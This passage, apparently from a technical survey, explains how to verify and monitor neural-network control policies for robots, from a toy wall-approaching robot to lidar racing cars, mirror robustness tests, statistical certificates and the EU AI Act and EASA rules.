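| First step | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Second step | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

After two steps the computed range extends below 0.5 m, so the method can't prove the half-metre requirement, even though the true distance always stays between 0.8 and 1.2 m. The error comes from combining a distance of 0.8 m with a move of 0.2 m, which only a robot at 1.2 m can make. A robot at 0.8 m reads at most 1 m and stands still. In a closed loop, such errors carry into the next step and grow.

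Splitting the range reduces the error because each piece contains fewer impossible combinations. If the method cuts the range at 1 m, the lower bound after one step is 0.7 m instead of 0.6 m. Then it splits the new range before the next step:

| Distance (m) | Longest reading (m) | Longest move (m) | Next distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
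| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Every result lies between 0.7 and 1.2 m, the same range the calculation started from. The same three rows therefore cover all later steps, and the robot never comes closer than 0.7 m.

If the method splits only the starting range, the false alarm returns on the third step. Akinwande and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect on two of their control problems. With the same number of pieces, splitting later states as well as the starting range made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took somewhat more time.

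The other remedy is to keep the link between distance and action. The ReLU unit's input is z = x + δ − 1, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the line 0.5z + 0.2 bounds its output. The robot moves half of that output, and the next distance x′ satisfies

x′ ≥ x − 0.5 · (0.5z + 0.2) = 0.75x − 0.25δ + 0.15 ≥ 0.7

Here the method uses the same x for the distance and the move. The remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation of the unit, and a single split into the unit's two phases removes it, giving the exact answer. In the zero phase the robot doesn't move, so it stays at 0.8 m or more. In the other phase x′ = 0.5x − 0.5δ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.8 m.

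### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network, because small networks can encode logic puzzles.

Each input between 0 and 1 can represent a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only if A and B are false and C is true. The ReLU unit max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of true and false. For each input x, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach zero only if some combination satisfies every clause. A solver that was fast on every network could therefore quickly tell whether any given set of such clauses can be satisfied. The contest organisers use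 100 networks built on a similar principle because they know the right answers in advance and can catch solvers that get them wrong.

Counting the inputs that violate a requirement is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions to such a puzzle. The paper therefore also proposes a randomised method that gives an approximate count with a provable probabilistic bound.

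Verifying a whole run is harder than verifying a single decision because a query about 50 steps contains 50 copies of the policy. A network with 100 hidden units therefore contributes 5,000 hidden units to the query. Temporal logic adds more difficulty because the method also has to track how much of the formula each run has satisfied so far. Not every query is hard, as the contest results show, but an engineer can't assume that a tool that took a minute on one network will finish on the next.

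#### What an approximate answer saves

Marzari and colleagues compare how much computation it takes to find the whole unsafe region exactly and approximately. PREMAP uses linear bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use probabilistic methods that accept a small error. VCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance task, and in Dubins rejoin one aircraft must join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Unsafe region covered | Error | Time |
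|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, giving up about a tenth of the region made the computation between 500 and 21,000 times faster. The survey gives no exact result for the other tasks. RF-ProVe was not always the fastest method. On a lunar landing task, it took 59 seconds to reach about the same coverage that ε-ProVe reached in 12.

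### Policies that the tools do not cover well

**Recurrent policies** carry a memory between steps, so their actions depend on the history as well as the current observation. A solver must be limited to memories that can occur. If the wall robot stored its previous distance, a solver that allowed any memory might report a failure at 0.6 m with a stored distance of 5 m. That failure is impossible because one step from 5 m takes the robot only to about 3 m. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods cannot distinguish possible memories from impossible ones. Even if they could, finding exactly which memories lead to unsafe actions would be at least as hard as the counting problem. Existing methods for recurrent policies look a fixed number of steps ahead, reduce the memory to a finite list of states, or require a known model of the environment.

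**Several agents** can together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Two robots that each avoid stationary obstacles may still drive into the same gap at the same moment. Checking all the agents together is hard because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking each agent separately is fast and easy to run in parallel, but it is an open question when this is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

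**Transformers**, the architecture behind language models and many recent robot policies, use multiplications and exponentials that don't split into linear phases as ReLU units do. They also take histories of varying length. The contest's queries about transformers are narrow. In one group, they have two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, and each pixel of a small image can change by 1 of 255 brightness levels. Another group includes transformers among image-generating networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range. Proving these properties is far from proving something about a policy with billions of parameters that controls a robot over many steps.

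The physics of the environment can make even a small ReLU policy hard to verify. Closed-loop verification tools don't yet support the simulated walking robots that are standard in reinforcement learning research.

### Training a policy that is easier to verify

An engineer who controls the training can make the later proof easier. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train on sets of observations instead of single ones. At each step, their method takes all observations within ε of the true state and computes a set that contains every action the policy could choose for them. Training then increases, in simplified form,

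Q(s, a) − (η/ε) · ln w

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return for the action a at the centre of the set, w is the width of the set, and η controls how much the width matters. The first term rewards good actions, and the second penalizes actions that vary a lot with sensor error.

For example, if the wall robot moves a quarter of the excess over 1 m instead of half, its moves vary half as much with the reading, so plain interval arithmetic raises the false alarm on the fourth step instead of the second. But with a perfect sensor, the robot then needs 13 steps instead of 6 to get from 5 m to within 1.1 m of the wall.

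Wendl and colleagues could verify set-trained agents with 96 hidden units for perturbations up to nine times larger than they could for agents from standard training. On a navigation task, the set-trained agent was also easier to verify with tools not used in training.

| Verification tool | Standard agent | Set-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
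| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

Set-based training took a little under twice as long as standard training on this task, and about five times as long when the network that estimates returns also processed sets. The resulting agents can be more cautious. For example, a set-trained quadrotor reached its goal later than one from standard training. The training itself doesn't guarantee anything, so the engineer still has to verify the finished policy.

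Wendl and colleagues also found that agents trained against attacks resisted those attacks but had no higher guaranteed minimum return than standard agents. They conclude that such training only helps against the attack it uses. This conclusion may be too strong, because the guaranteed minimum can be low either because the agent is fragile or because the bounds are loose. The true worst case lies between the guarantee and the return under the strongest known attack.

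Another approach is to use a solver during training. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, use the solver's counterexamples to correct the policy as it learns. In the grid puzzles Frozen Lake and Sokoban, this reduced training episodes by up to 70 percent. The solver must be able to check the requirement quickly, because the check runs many times.

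### Does a statistical guarantee count as verification?

Some researchers reserve the word "verification" for proofs. Wendl and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need formal guarantees, and that attacks and methods based on random smoothing cannot provide a provable lower bound on the worst return. Sampling more runs cannot rule out a bad input, and an attacker will look for one. A buyer who hears "verified" may also wrongly assume that failure is impossible.

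By contrast, Marzari and colleagues' survey treats formal and probabilistic methods as two branches of verification and recommends probabilistic guarantees where worst-case analysis is intractable. For a large policy, a statistical guarantee is often the only realistic one. It also estimates how often the policy fails, which a worst-case proof does not.

Proofs can be wrong too, since the code that produces them can have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, although both tools use methods meant to be sound. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the extremes, had two, but it settled far fewer queries. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none and came second overall.

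SobolBox is still not a verifier in the statistical sense. Although its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound", they come with no distribution and no calculated confidence. A result that has both can be called verification, preferably "statistical verification", because others can check the calculation and refute the claim with new data. The result should also include the length of the runs.

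Suppose the wall robot's sensor error is drawn independently at each step, uniformly between −0.51 and 0.51 m. A solver would refute the half-metre requirement with a nine-step run from 5 m in which almost every reading is 0.51 m too long. This counterexample matters even though the probability of breaking the requirement within nine steps is less than one in a billion billion. The robot never moves backward, so each unusually long reading brings it permanently closer to the wall, and on average it breaks the requirement after about 330 steps.

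## Checking the assumptions against the real system

Every verdict so far concerns a model. For the wall robot with a sensor error of up to 0.5 m, the proof has this form:

if the sensor never errs by more than 0.5 m, readings arrive on time and the robot moves as commanded, then it never comes closer than 0.5 m to the wall

A solver can check that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but only measuring the hardware can show whether a particular robot meets those conditions. If it doesn't, the robot can crash even though the proof is correct.

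If the proof is correct, the robot can break its requirement only when an assumption fails, so

P(requirement broken) ≤ P(some assumption fails)

Given the proof, an engineer who observes 459 independent runs in which every assumption holds can claim with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs under the same conditions violate the requirement. Without the proof, 459 independent test runs that all meet the requirement would support the same claim. A proof is more useful after retraining, because the earlier test runs don't apply to the new policy, while the sensor measurements usually do. They don't if the new policy takes the robot to places where the sensor is less accurate.

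### A racing car and its reflections

The F1/10 is a racing car a tenth the size of a real one. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks in simulation to steer it from lidar readings alone through right-angled corridor bends at up to 2.4 m/s. They trained with DDPG and TD3, rewarding each step without a crash and slightly penalizing sharp steering. They required a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one bend.

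The model calculates each lidar distance exactly from the car's position and the layout of the walls, so the proofs cover different starting positions but not sensor errors.

The verification tool Verisig cut the starting range into pieces 0.2 to 0.5 cm wide and averaged 1 to 2.5 hours per piece. It spent only about a tenth of this time on the network. The lidar was harder, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow each case separately. Verisig proved the requirement for 7 of 12 controllers that used 21 rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces for one controller, and with 61 rays it failed on both controllers.

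Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the 12 controllers in a real corridor of the same dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table groups the controllers by algorithm and by whether Verisig had verified them.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
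| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar reports open space where there is a wall. Covering the shiny surfaces removed most of these faults, but the remaining ones still caused crashes.

With the reflective surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), so the table doesn't really support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" when reflections are absent. With the surfaces uncovered, the two verified DDPG controllers performed worst. The hardware trials also used a looser safety criterion than the proofs, since a run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, even if it came closer than 0.3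 m.

How hard the controllers were to verify may have been more informative than whether they passed. Verisig could verify the TD3 controllers with pieces 0.5 cm wide, but it needed 0.2 cm pieces for the two DDPG controllers, whose paths depended strongly on the starting position. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may also be less robust to disturbed inputs, but seven controllers are too few to confirm this.

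The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays around the bend. Four controllers that were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of the simulated ones. Even with this fault known, neither algorithm produced a controller that withstood it.

#### Learning the faults from recorded runs

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, added the faults to the model. From 115 recorded runs of the same car, they trained a network to predict which rays go missing at each position, and the model sets those rays to the lidar's maximum range. They also trained a denoiser, a network meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller. Using Verisig, they then proved that one TD3 controller with the denoiser takes the bend safely under the predicted faults.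 The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took three hours each on average.

This proof depends on the fault model, and the evidence for the model is mixed. Waite and colleagues had too few real runs to keep any for testing, so they trained the model on all of them. To check it, they simulated four controllers with the predicted faults and compared the results with the real runs. Three controllers were safe in 80, 90 and 90 percent of real runs, and the model predicted 88, 92 and 98 percent. The fourth crashed in all ten real runs, but the model predicted a 29 percent chance of a safe run. If that prediction were correct, ten crashes in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

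Larger fault models reproduced the recorded scans better, but their predicted crash rates were no closer to the real ones, a common sign of overfitting. The average error in the steering command was small, but on some scans it equalled the full steering range of 30°. Waite and colleagues left hardware tests of the verified system to future work.

A wider assumption, such as "any five of the 21 rays may be missing", would also cover a shiny bin that someone moves to the other side of the corridor. But at every step, the proof would have to allow for all 20,349 ways to choose the five rays.

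### A certificate from a simulator

Another approach is to train and verify the policy over a much wider range of conditions in simulation, hoping that the extra margin covers whatever the model leaves out. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tried this on a pole on a cart and on a quadrotor. They trained neural network policies with an evolution strategy instead of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The strategy makes random changes to the weights, scores complete runs, and moves the weights in the directions that scored best.

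Training begins with a region of starting states that a simple linear controller can provably handle if a linear model of the machine is accurate. After each round of training, a statistical test draws random starting states from the region, together with random disturbances. Runs that break a safety limit or earn too low a return join the training set, and the policy trains again. If the test finds no such runs, the region grows along one axis and the process repeats until no axis can grow further. The final certificate states, with confidence 1 − δ, that

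P(J < (1 − τ)β or C > 0) ≤ ε

Here J is the return of a random run, β is the lowest return in the training set, τ is an allowed shortfall, and C measures violations of the safety limits. Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1 percent.

The bound is the same kind as the one for clean test runs, and repeated attempts weaken it. Each attempt has up to a 1 percent chance of passing a policy that fails too often. Over twenty attempts, the chance that at least one bad policy passes is up to 18 percent. An engineer who uses this method should therefore test the finished policy once more on new scenarios and report that result.

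The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so if these figures are ratios of volume, the regions' axes grew by about the same amount in both systems, 57 percent on average.

Curcio and colleagues trained four agents with variants of the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC in randomised simulators. The agents reached similar returns in training, but all four failed the statistical test. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke a safety limit.

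| Policy | Cart-pole, certified region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, certified region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with safety constraints | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

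The evolution strategy had an advantage in this comparison because it had counterexamples to train on and far more computing power. It ran on 1,000 processor cores for about 2.5 hours for the cart-pole and 14 hours for the quadrotor, while the SAC agents trained on a single desktop processor for about 4 and 10 hours. Curcio and colleagues also left the failed agents out of the hardware trials, so the study doesn't show whether those agents would have failed on hardware too.

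#### The fan and the second simulator

The hardware trials compared the linear controller with two policies from the evolution strategy, one of which had trained with small random errors in its observations and actions. In some trials, a powerful fan blew on the machine. Neither certificate covered wind, so these trials tested the policies outside their bounds. On the cart-pole, the policy trained with noise settled in 62 to 86 steps (less than two seconds), while the other needed 910 to 1,000 steps. On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed in the wind and both learned policies completed the course. The results are encouraging, but Curcio and colleagues don't express the fan's force in terms of their model, so it's unclear how far outside the bounds the trials went.

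Before the real flights, Curcio and colleagues tested the quadrotor policies in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had configured to resemble the real machine. The final policies flew the course, but two policies from the first stage of training did not, although they had passed the same statistical test on the smaller region. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving from simulation to hardware. A larger region may well help, but the final policies had also trained for longer, and the comparison involves only two policies of each kind. The failures do show that a certificate obtained in one simulator may not hold even in another simulator.

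### Mirrors on the workbench

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms with mirrors in the scene, a condition that earlier robustness tests for robot arms had left out. The researchers placed one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace, or gave the tabletop a mirrored surface. Their tests build on the benchmark in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which varies backgrounds, lighting, clutter and target objects, but not reflections.

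These policies didn't learn mainly by trial and error. RoboDojo supplies 3,500 demonstrations, generated automatically or recorded by remote control, and four of the five simulated policies are versions released for this benchmark. One of the four, VPP2, starts from a general video-generation model adapted to manipulation (*Video Prediction Policy 2*, 2026). The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, is a general-purpose model that controlled the arms through software tools. Liu and colleagues gave none of the five extra training for mirrors. The table shows the percentage of successful runs across eight tasks.

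| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

Much of the drop occurs because an upright mirror is also an obstacle. Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for two policies with matte panels of the same shape. Their paired counts imply that WALL-OSS succeeded in about 26 percent of runs with one matte panel, hardly more than the 22 percent with one mirror. The difference was larger with two panels, at 34 percent for matte panels and 15 percent for mirrors.

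The mirrored tabletop is better evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacle. On three grasping tasks, the mirrored tabletop cut VPP2's success rate from 97.8 to 4.4 percent. In 95.6 percent of the mirrored runs, the gripper closed on empty air and lifted at least once. On a real robot arm, a mirrored tabletop cut the success rates of two other policies from 77.5 to 27.5 percent and from 60 to 10 percent.

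GPT-6 Astra lost the least, but its arms touched a mirror in 55 percent of runs with one mirror and 85 percent of runs with two. The benchmark doesn't count contact as failure. If it did, Astra would have come last in both conditions.

A bound on pixel noise would not have covered these mirrors. The policies relied on objects being where the camera shows them, an assumption too obvious for anyone to write down. The racing car had a related problem with lidar seven years earlier. Failure reports about other robots, including ones with different sensors, are therefore an easy way to find conditions missing from the list of uncertainties.

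### Measuring errors on other hardware

An engineer who sets a bound from measurements on ten robots can't confirm it on the same ten. The check needs robots, rooms and days that weren't used to set the bound, and an independent instrument, such as a tape measure or a motion-capture system. Waite and colleagues had no record of the car's true position, so they estimated it with the help of the lidar model. Any error in that estimate could then end up in the fault model.

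Suppose the bound on the wall robot's sensor error is 0.2 m, and ten new robots all stay within it. By the formula for clean runs, the engineer can then say with 95 percent confidence only that at most 26 percent of robots exceed the bound. To lower that limit to 1 percent, 299 robots must all stay within the bound. More readings from the same ten robots would not lower it. A small manufacturer may do better to measure the sensor on every robot before delivery.

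If a new robot exceeds the bound, the engineer has to widen it and repeat the proof. The engineer then has to check the wider bound on more robots, because the measurement that prompted the change can't also confirm the new bound.

The model of the robot's motion needs the same kind of check, which compares the predicted next state with the one the robot actually reaches. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, describe how to turn such differences into a bound γ that depends on the state x and the action u:

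|E[f̂(x, u)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here f is a simple model and f̂ is a detailed simulator with random noise. The bound can be tight where the simple model is accurate, so a controller doesn't have to be equally cautious everywhere. An earlier version of the method ignored the noise, and 44 of 1,000 simulated TurtleBot runs ended in collisions. The new bound applies to the average next state, so a single step can still exceed it. It also assumes that the detailed simulator is close to reality, which the engineer has to check on the machine. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) makes this check by running controllers on wheeled robots and a quadruped after verifying them in a simulator that includes the measured gap. All the demonstrations succeeded.

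### Testing just outside the bounds

No measurement can guarantee that a bound will always hold, so it helps to know what happens when the bound is slightly exceeded. The table gives three tests of this for the wall robot, starting from 5 m. The original policy moves half the excess over 1 m, and the repaired policy for delayed sensors moves a quarter of it.

| Policy | Assumption in the proof | Test | Result |
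|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sensor error of at most 0.2 m | Readings 0.3 m too long | Never closer than 0.7 m |
| Original | Level floor | Slope adds 1 cm per step | Breaks the requirement on step 58 |
| Repaired | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps | Stops 0.44 m from the wall |

Each extra centimetre of sensor error brings the robot at most 1 cm closer to the wall, so it loses its margin gradually and still meets the requirement with an error well beyond 0.2 m. But any slope that keeps the robot rolling will eventually break the requirement, and a 50-step test would miss the failure in the table. A single extra step of delay makes the repaired policy unsafe. The engineer should therefore put the most effort into measuring the slope and the delay, even if the sensor error looks like the bigger problem.

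On real hardware, such tests need a setup where failure does little damage, such as one with a foam wall. They should first change one assumption at a time, so that the cause of a failure is clear, and then combine the changes that were harmless on their own.

### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

Sensors age and people move furniture, so a bound that held during testing may fail later. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a separate monitor for each assumption in a proof. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption currently holds. The engineer calibrates it on data so that when it outputs 0.9, the assumption holds about 90 percent of the time. If the proof needs every assumption and the assumptions are independent, the system can multiply the outputs. Three monitors at 0.95 give a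 combined confidence of 0.86.

The combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones in tests on a car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. Ruchkin and colleagues also measure overconfidence separately from other errors, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one.

For the wall robot, a second distance sensor accurate to 0.1 m can monitor the first. If the proof allows errors of up to 0.5 m in the first sensor, a difference of more than 0.6 m between the two readings shows that the assumption has failed, while a difference of at most 0.4 m shows that it holds. A difference between these values is consistent with either, so a cautious engineer sets the alarm to go off above 0.4 m.

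Without a second sensor, the robot can still compare the change in its reading with the length of its last move. This exposes a delayed reading on the first step, when the robot moves 2 m but the reading stays at 5 m. The comparison can't expose a constant bias, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels the bias.

A monitor that raises the alarm for harmless errors will soon annoy its operators enough that they switch it off. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses this by computing the weakest assumption on a network's outputs that still keeps the whole system safe, and monitoring that. The same idea works for the wall robot's sensor. At distance x, the robot can safely move up to x − 0.5 metres. It moves 0.5(o − 1) metres when the reading o is above 1 m, so the move is safe whenever

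o ≤ 2x

At 5 m from the wall, even a reading of 10 m does no harm on that step, but at 0.55 m the reading must not exceed 1.1 m. A monitor based on this limit would ignore a 0.6 m error at the start of a run and raise an alarm if the error persisted near the wall. The monitor still needs an independent estimate of x and must allow for the error in that estimate.

These monitors only cover assumptions that someone has written down. A general anomaly detector, which flags any input unlike the training data, might also detect a mirror. But its alarms are hard to interpret. In an example from Ruchkin and colleagues, the detector flags an unusual image of a stop sign, and it's unclear how much this undermines a proof that the car won't collide.

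### When an assumption fails

The engineer has to decide in advance how the system will respond to an alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues mention a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre and a request for human help. The wall robot can stop. The racing car has less time and could not wait for human help, because at top speed it travels 24 cm between lidar scans. If it is heading straight for a wall 30 cm away, it will receive only one more scan before it hits. The alarm therefore has to come much earlier, and the backup controller must not depend on the missing rays.

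The backup needs its own proof. For example, a quadrotor that loses its position estimate can't stop in mid-air, so the engineer has to show that it can land without that estimate.

The guarantee doesn't automatically return when the readings go back to normal. In the earlier example, the wall robot was 0.8 m from the wall when its sensor recovered. A proof that covers all starting distances of at least 0.5 m applies again from that point, but a proof that covers only runs starting at 5 m does not. The backup controller should stay in control until the robot's state is back inside the proof's starting set.

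Each alarm also provides new data for checking the bounds. If the same bound fails repeatedly, the engineer needs a better sensor or a new proof with a wider bound. A crash without an alarm is more serious because it may mean that a condition is missing from the list. Other robots of the same type are then exposed to that condition too, so the operator should restrict where they run until the engineer has found the cause and repeated the verification with it included.

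## Writing down the claim for a reviewer or regulator

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the verification can check only what the engineer wrote down. For the wall robot, a complete claim fits in one table. Suppose the manufacturer fixes a bound for each uncertainty, then checks all the bounds on 299 robots picked at random from the production line.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the wall robot |
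|---|---|
| Policy | Version 1.0, which moves 0.5 · max(0, o − 1) metres at reading o, in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Operating domain | Straight approach to a flat, matte wall on a dry, level indoor floor, with nothing in between, starting at rest 1 to 10 m away |
| Environment model | x′ = x − m · 0.5 · max(0, x + δ − 1) |
| Sensor error δ | −0.4 to 0.4 m, may change at every step. Largest error measured: 0.31 m |
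| Movement factor m (actual move divided by commanded move) | 0 to 1.5, may change at every step. Largest factor measured: 1.2 |
| Delay | None, because the robot takes a new reading after it stops. Timing logs confirm this |
| Requirement in words | The robot never comes closer than 0.5 m to the wall, however long it runs |
| Requirement as a formula | For every x₀ from 1 to 10 and all sequences of δ and m within their bounds, x_t ≥ 0.5 for every t ≥ 0 |
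| Method and tool | Invariant set x ≥ 0.6, checked by hand |
| Verdict | Proved for the model. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of robots from this line exceed any bound |
| Excluded | Reaching the wall on time, people, mirrors, pushes, retrained policies, sensors not measured in the past year |

The reviewer can check the proof in one line. At a distance x of at least 0.6 m, the robot moves at most 0.75(x − 0.6) metres, so

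x′ ≥ x − 0.75(x − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.25(x − 0.6) ≥ 0.6

The remaining 10 cm cover rounding in the robot's arithmetic. If rounding carries the robot slightly past 0.6 m, it reads less than 1 m there and stands still.

For a trained network, the policy entry should give the file and its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a weight. It should also list any software that filters or scales the readings, and state whether the agent picks its most probable action or draws one at random. If a solver produced the result, the reviewer needs its version, settings and query files to repeat the run. The engineer should also report any queries the solver left undecided.

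The operating domain describes the conditions in which the agent is allowed to run, and the uncertainty entries bound what can go wrong under those conditions. To account for mirrors, the manufacturer must either ban them from the building in the operating domain, or measure their effect on the sensor and widen the uncertainty bound to include it.

The verdict combines a proof with measurements, and only the measurements have a confidence level. The manufacturer measured the sensor, the wheels and the timing on the same 299 robots, so one count covers all three assumptions. If it had used a separate group of 299 robots for each, the risks would add up, and the claim would weaken to at most 3 percent of robots with 85 percent confidence.

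### Two claims that nobody can check

**"Robust to noise"** leaves out which signal is noisy, how large the noise is, whether it changes from step to step, what the robot must still achieve, which policy version was tested or verified, and by what method. The wall robot keeps its distance if its readings are off by up to 0.4 m, but breaks its requirement on the fifth step if they are 0.8 m too long, and the phrase could describe either case. An engineer could write it after a proof, or after watching the average return hold up in a few noisy simulator runs.

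The claim "verified safe" leaves out the requirement, the environment model, the bounds, the method and the list of exclusions. An engineer who had checked only the network could make this claim about the wall robot with the delayed sensor, even though that robot hits the wall.

It helps to ask what observation would refute a claim. If a robot stays within every bound in the table and still comes closer than 0.5 m, the proof or the model is wrong. If many new robots have sensor errors above 0.4 m, the evidence for that bound was misleading. A promise of only "verified safe" can't be refuted this way, because the seller can answer any crash by saying the verification did not cover it.

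### The AI Act sets a duty but no method

None of the texts discussed below requires an engineer to prove robustness. Only the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its robustness requirement does not apply yet.

That duty covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as employment or critical infrastructure and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. The article doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or the size of disturbance a system must withstand. It requires the Commission to encourage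 benchmarks and measurement methods, but leaves open whether to use proof or testing.

The article accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a runtime monitor with a backup controller can count as one. It addresses attacks separately and calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Its clause on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after sale, so it does not cover a policy that has finished training, even though such a policy also influences its own later inputs.

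"As resilient as possible" sets no obvious limit. The wall robot would tolerate a sensor error of 1.5 m if it stopped 2 m from the wall instead of 1 m, and a robot that never moved would tolerate any error. A manufacturer can set a sensible limit by stating what the robot must still achieve, such as coming within 1.1 m of the wall. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

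The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says that the amendment treats machinery as a special case, so the second date might not apply to a robot manufacturer.

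The delay also gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the Act's technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform with the corresponding duties. These standards may therefore matter more to engineers than the article's wording.

### Aviation guidance now includes reinforcement learning

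The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing both guidance and binding rules, but so far only the guidance covers reinforcement learning. Its March 2024 concept paper addressed machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be remote or absent. The draft was open for comment until 12 August.

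EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. A company with a learned flight controller can prepare from the draft guidance, but neither the guidance nor the proposed rules are binding. Slides in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) show that the related industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was also unpublished in June 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year.

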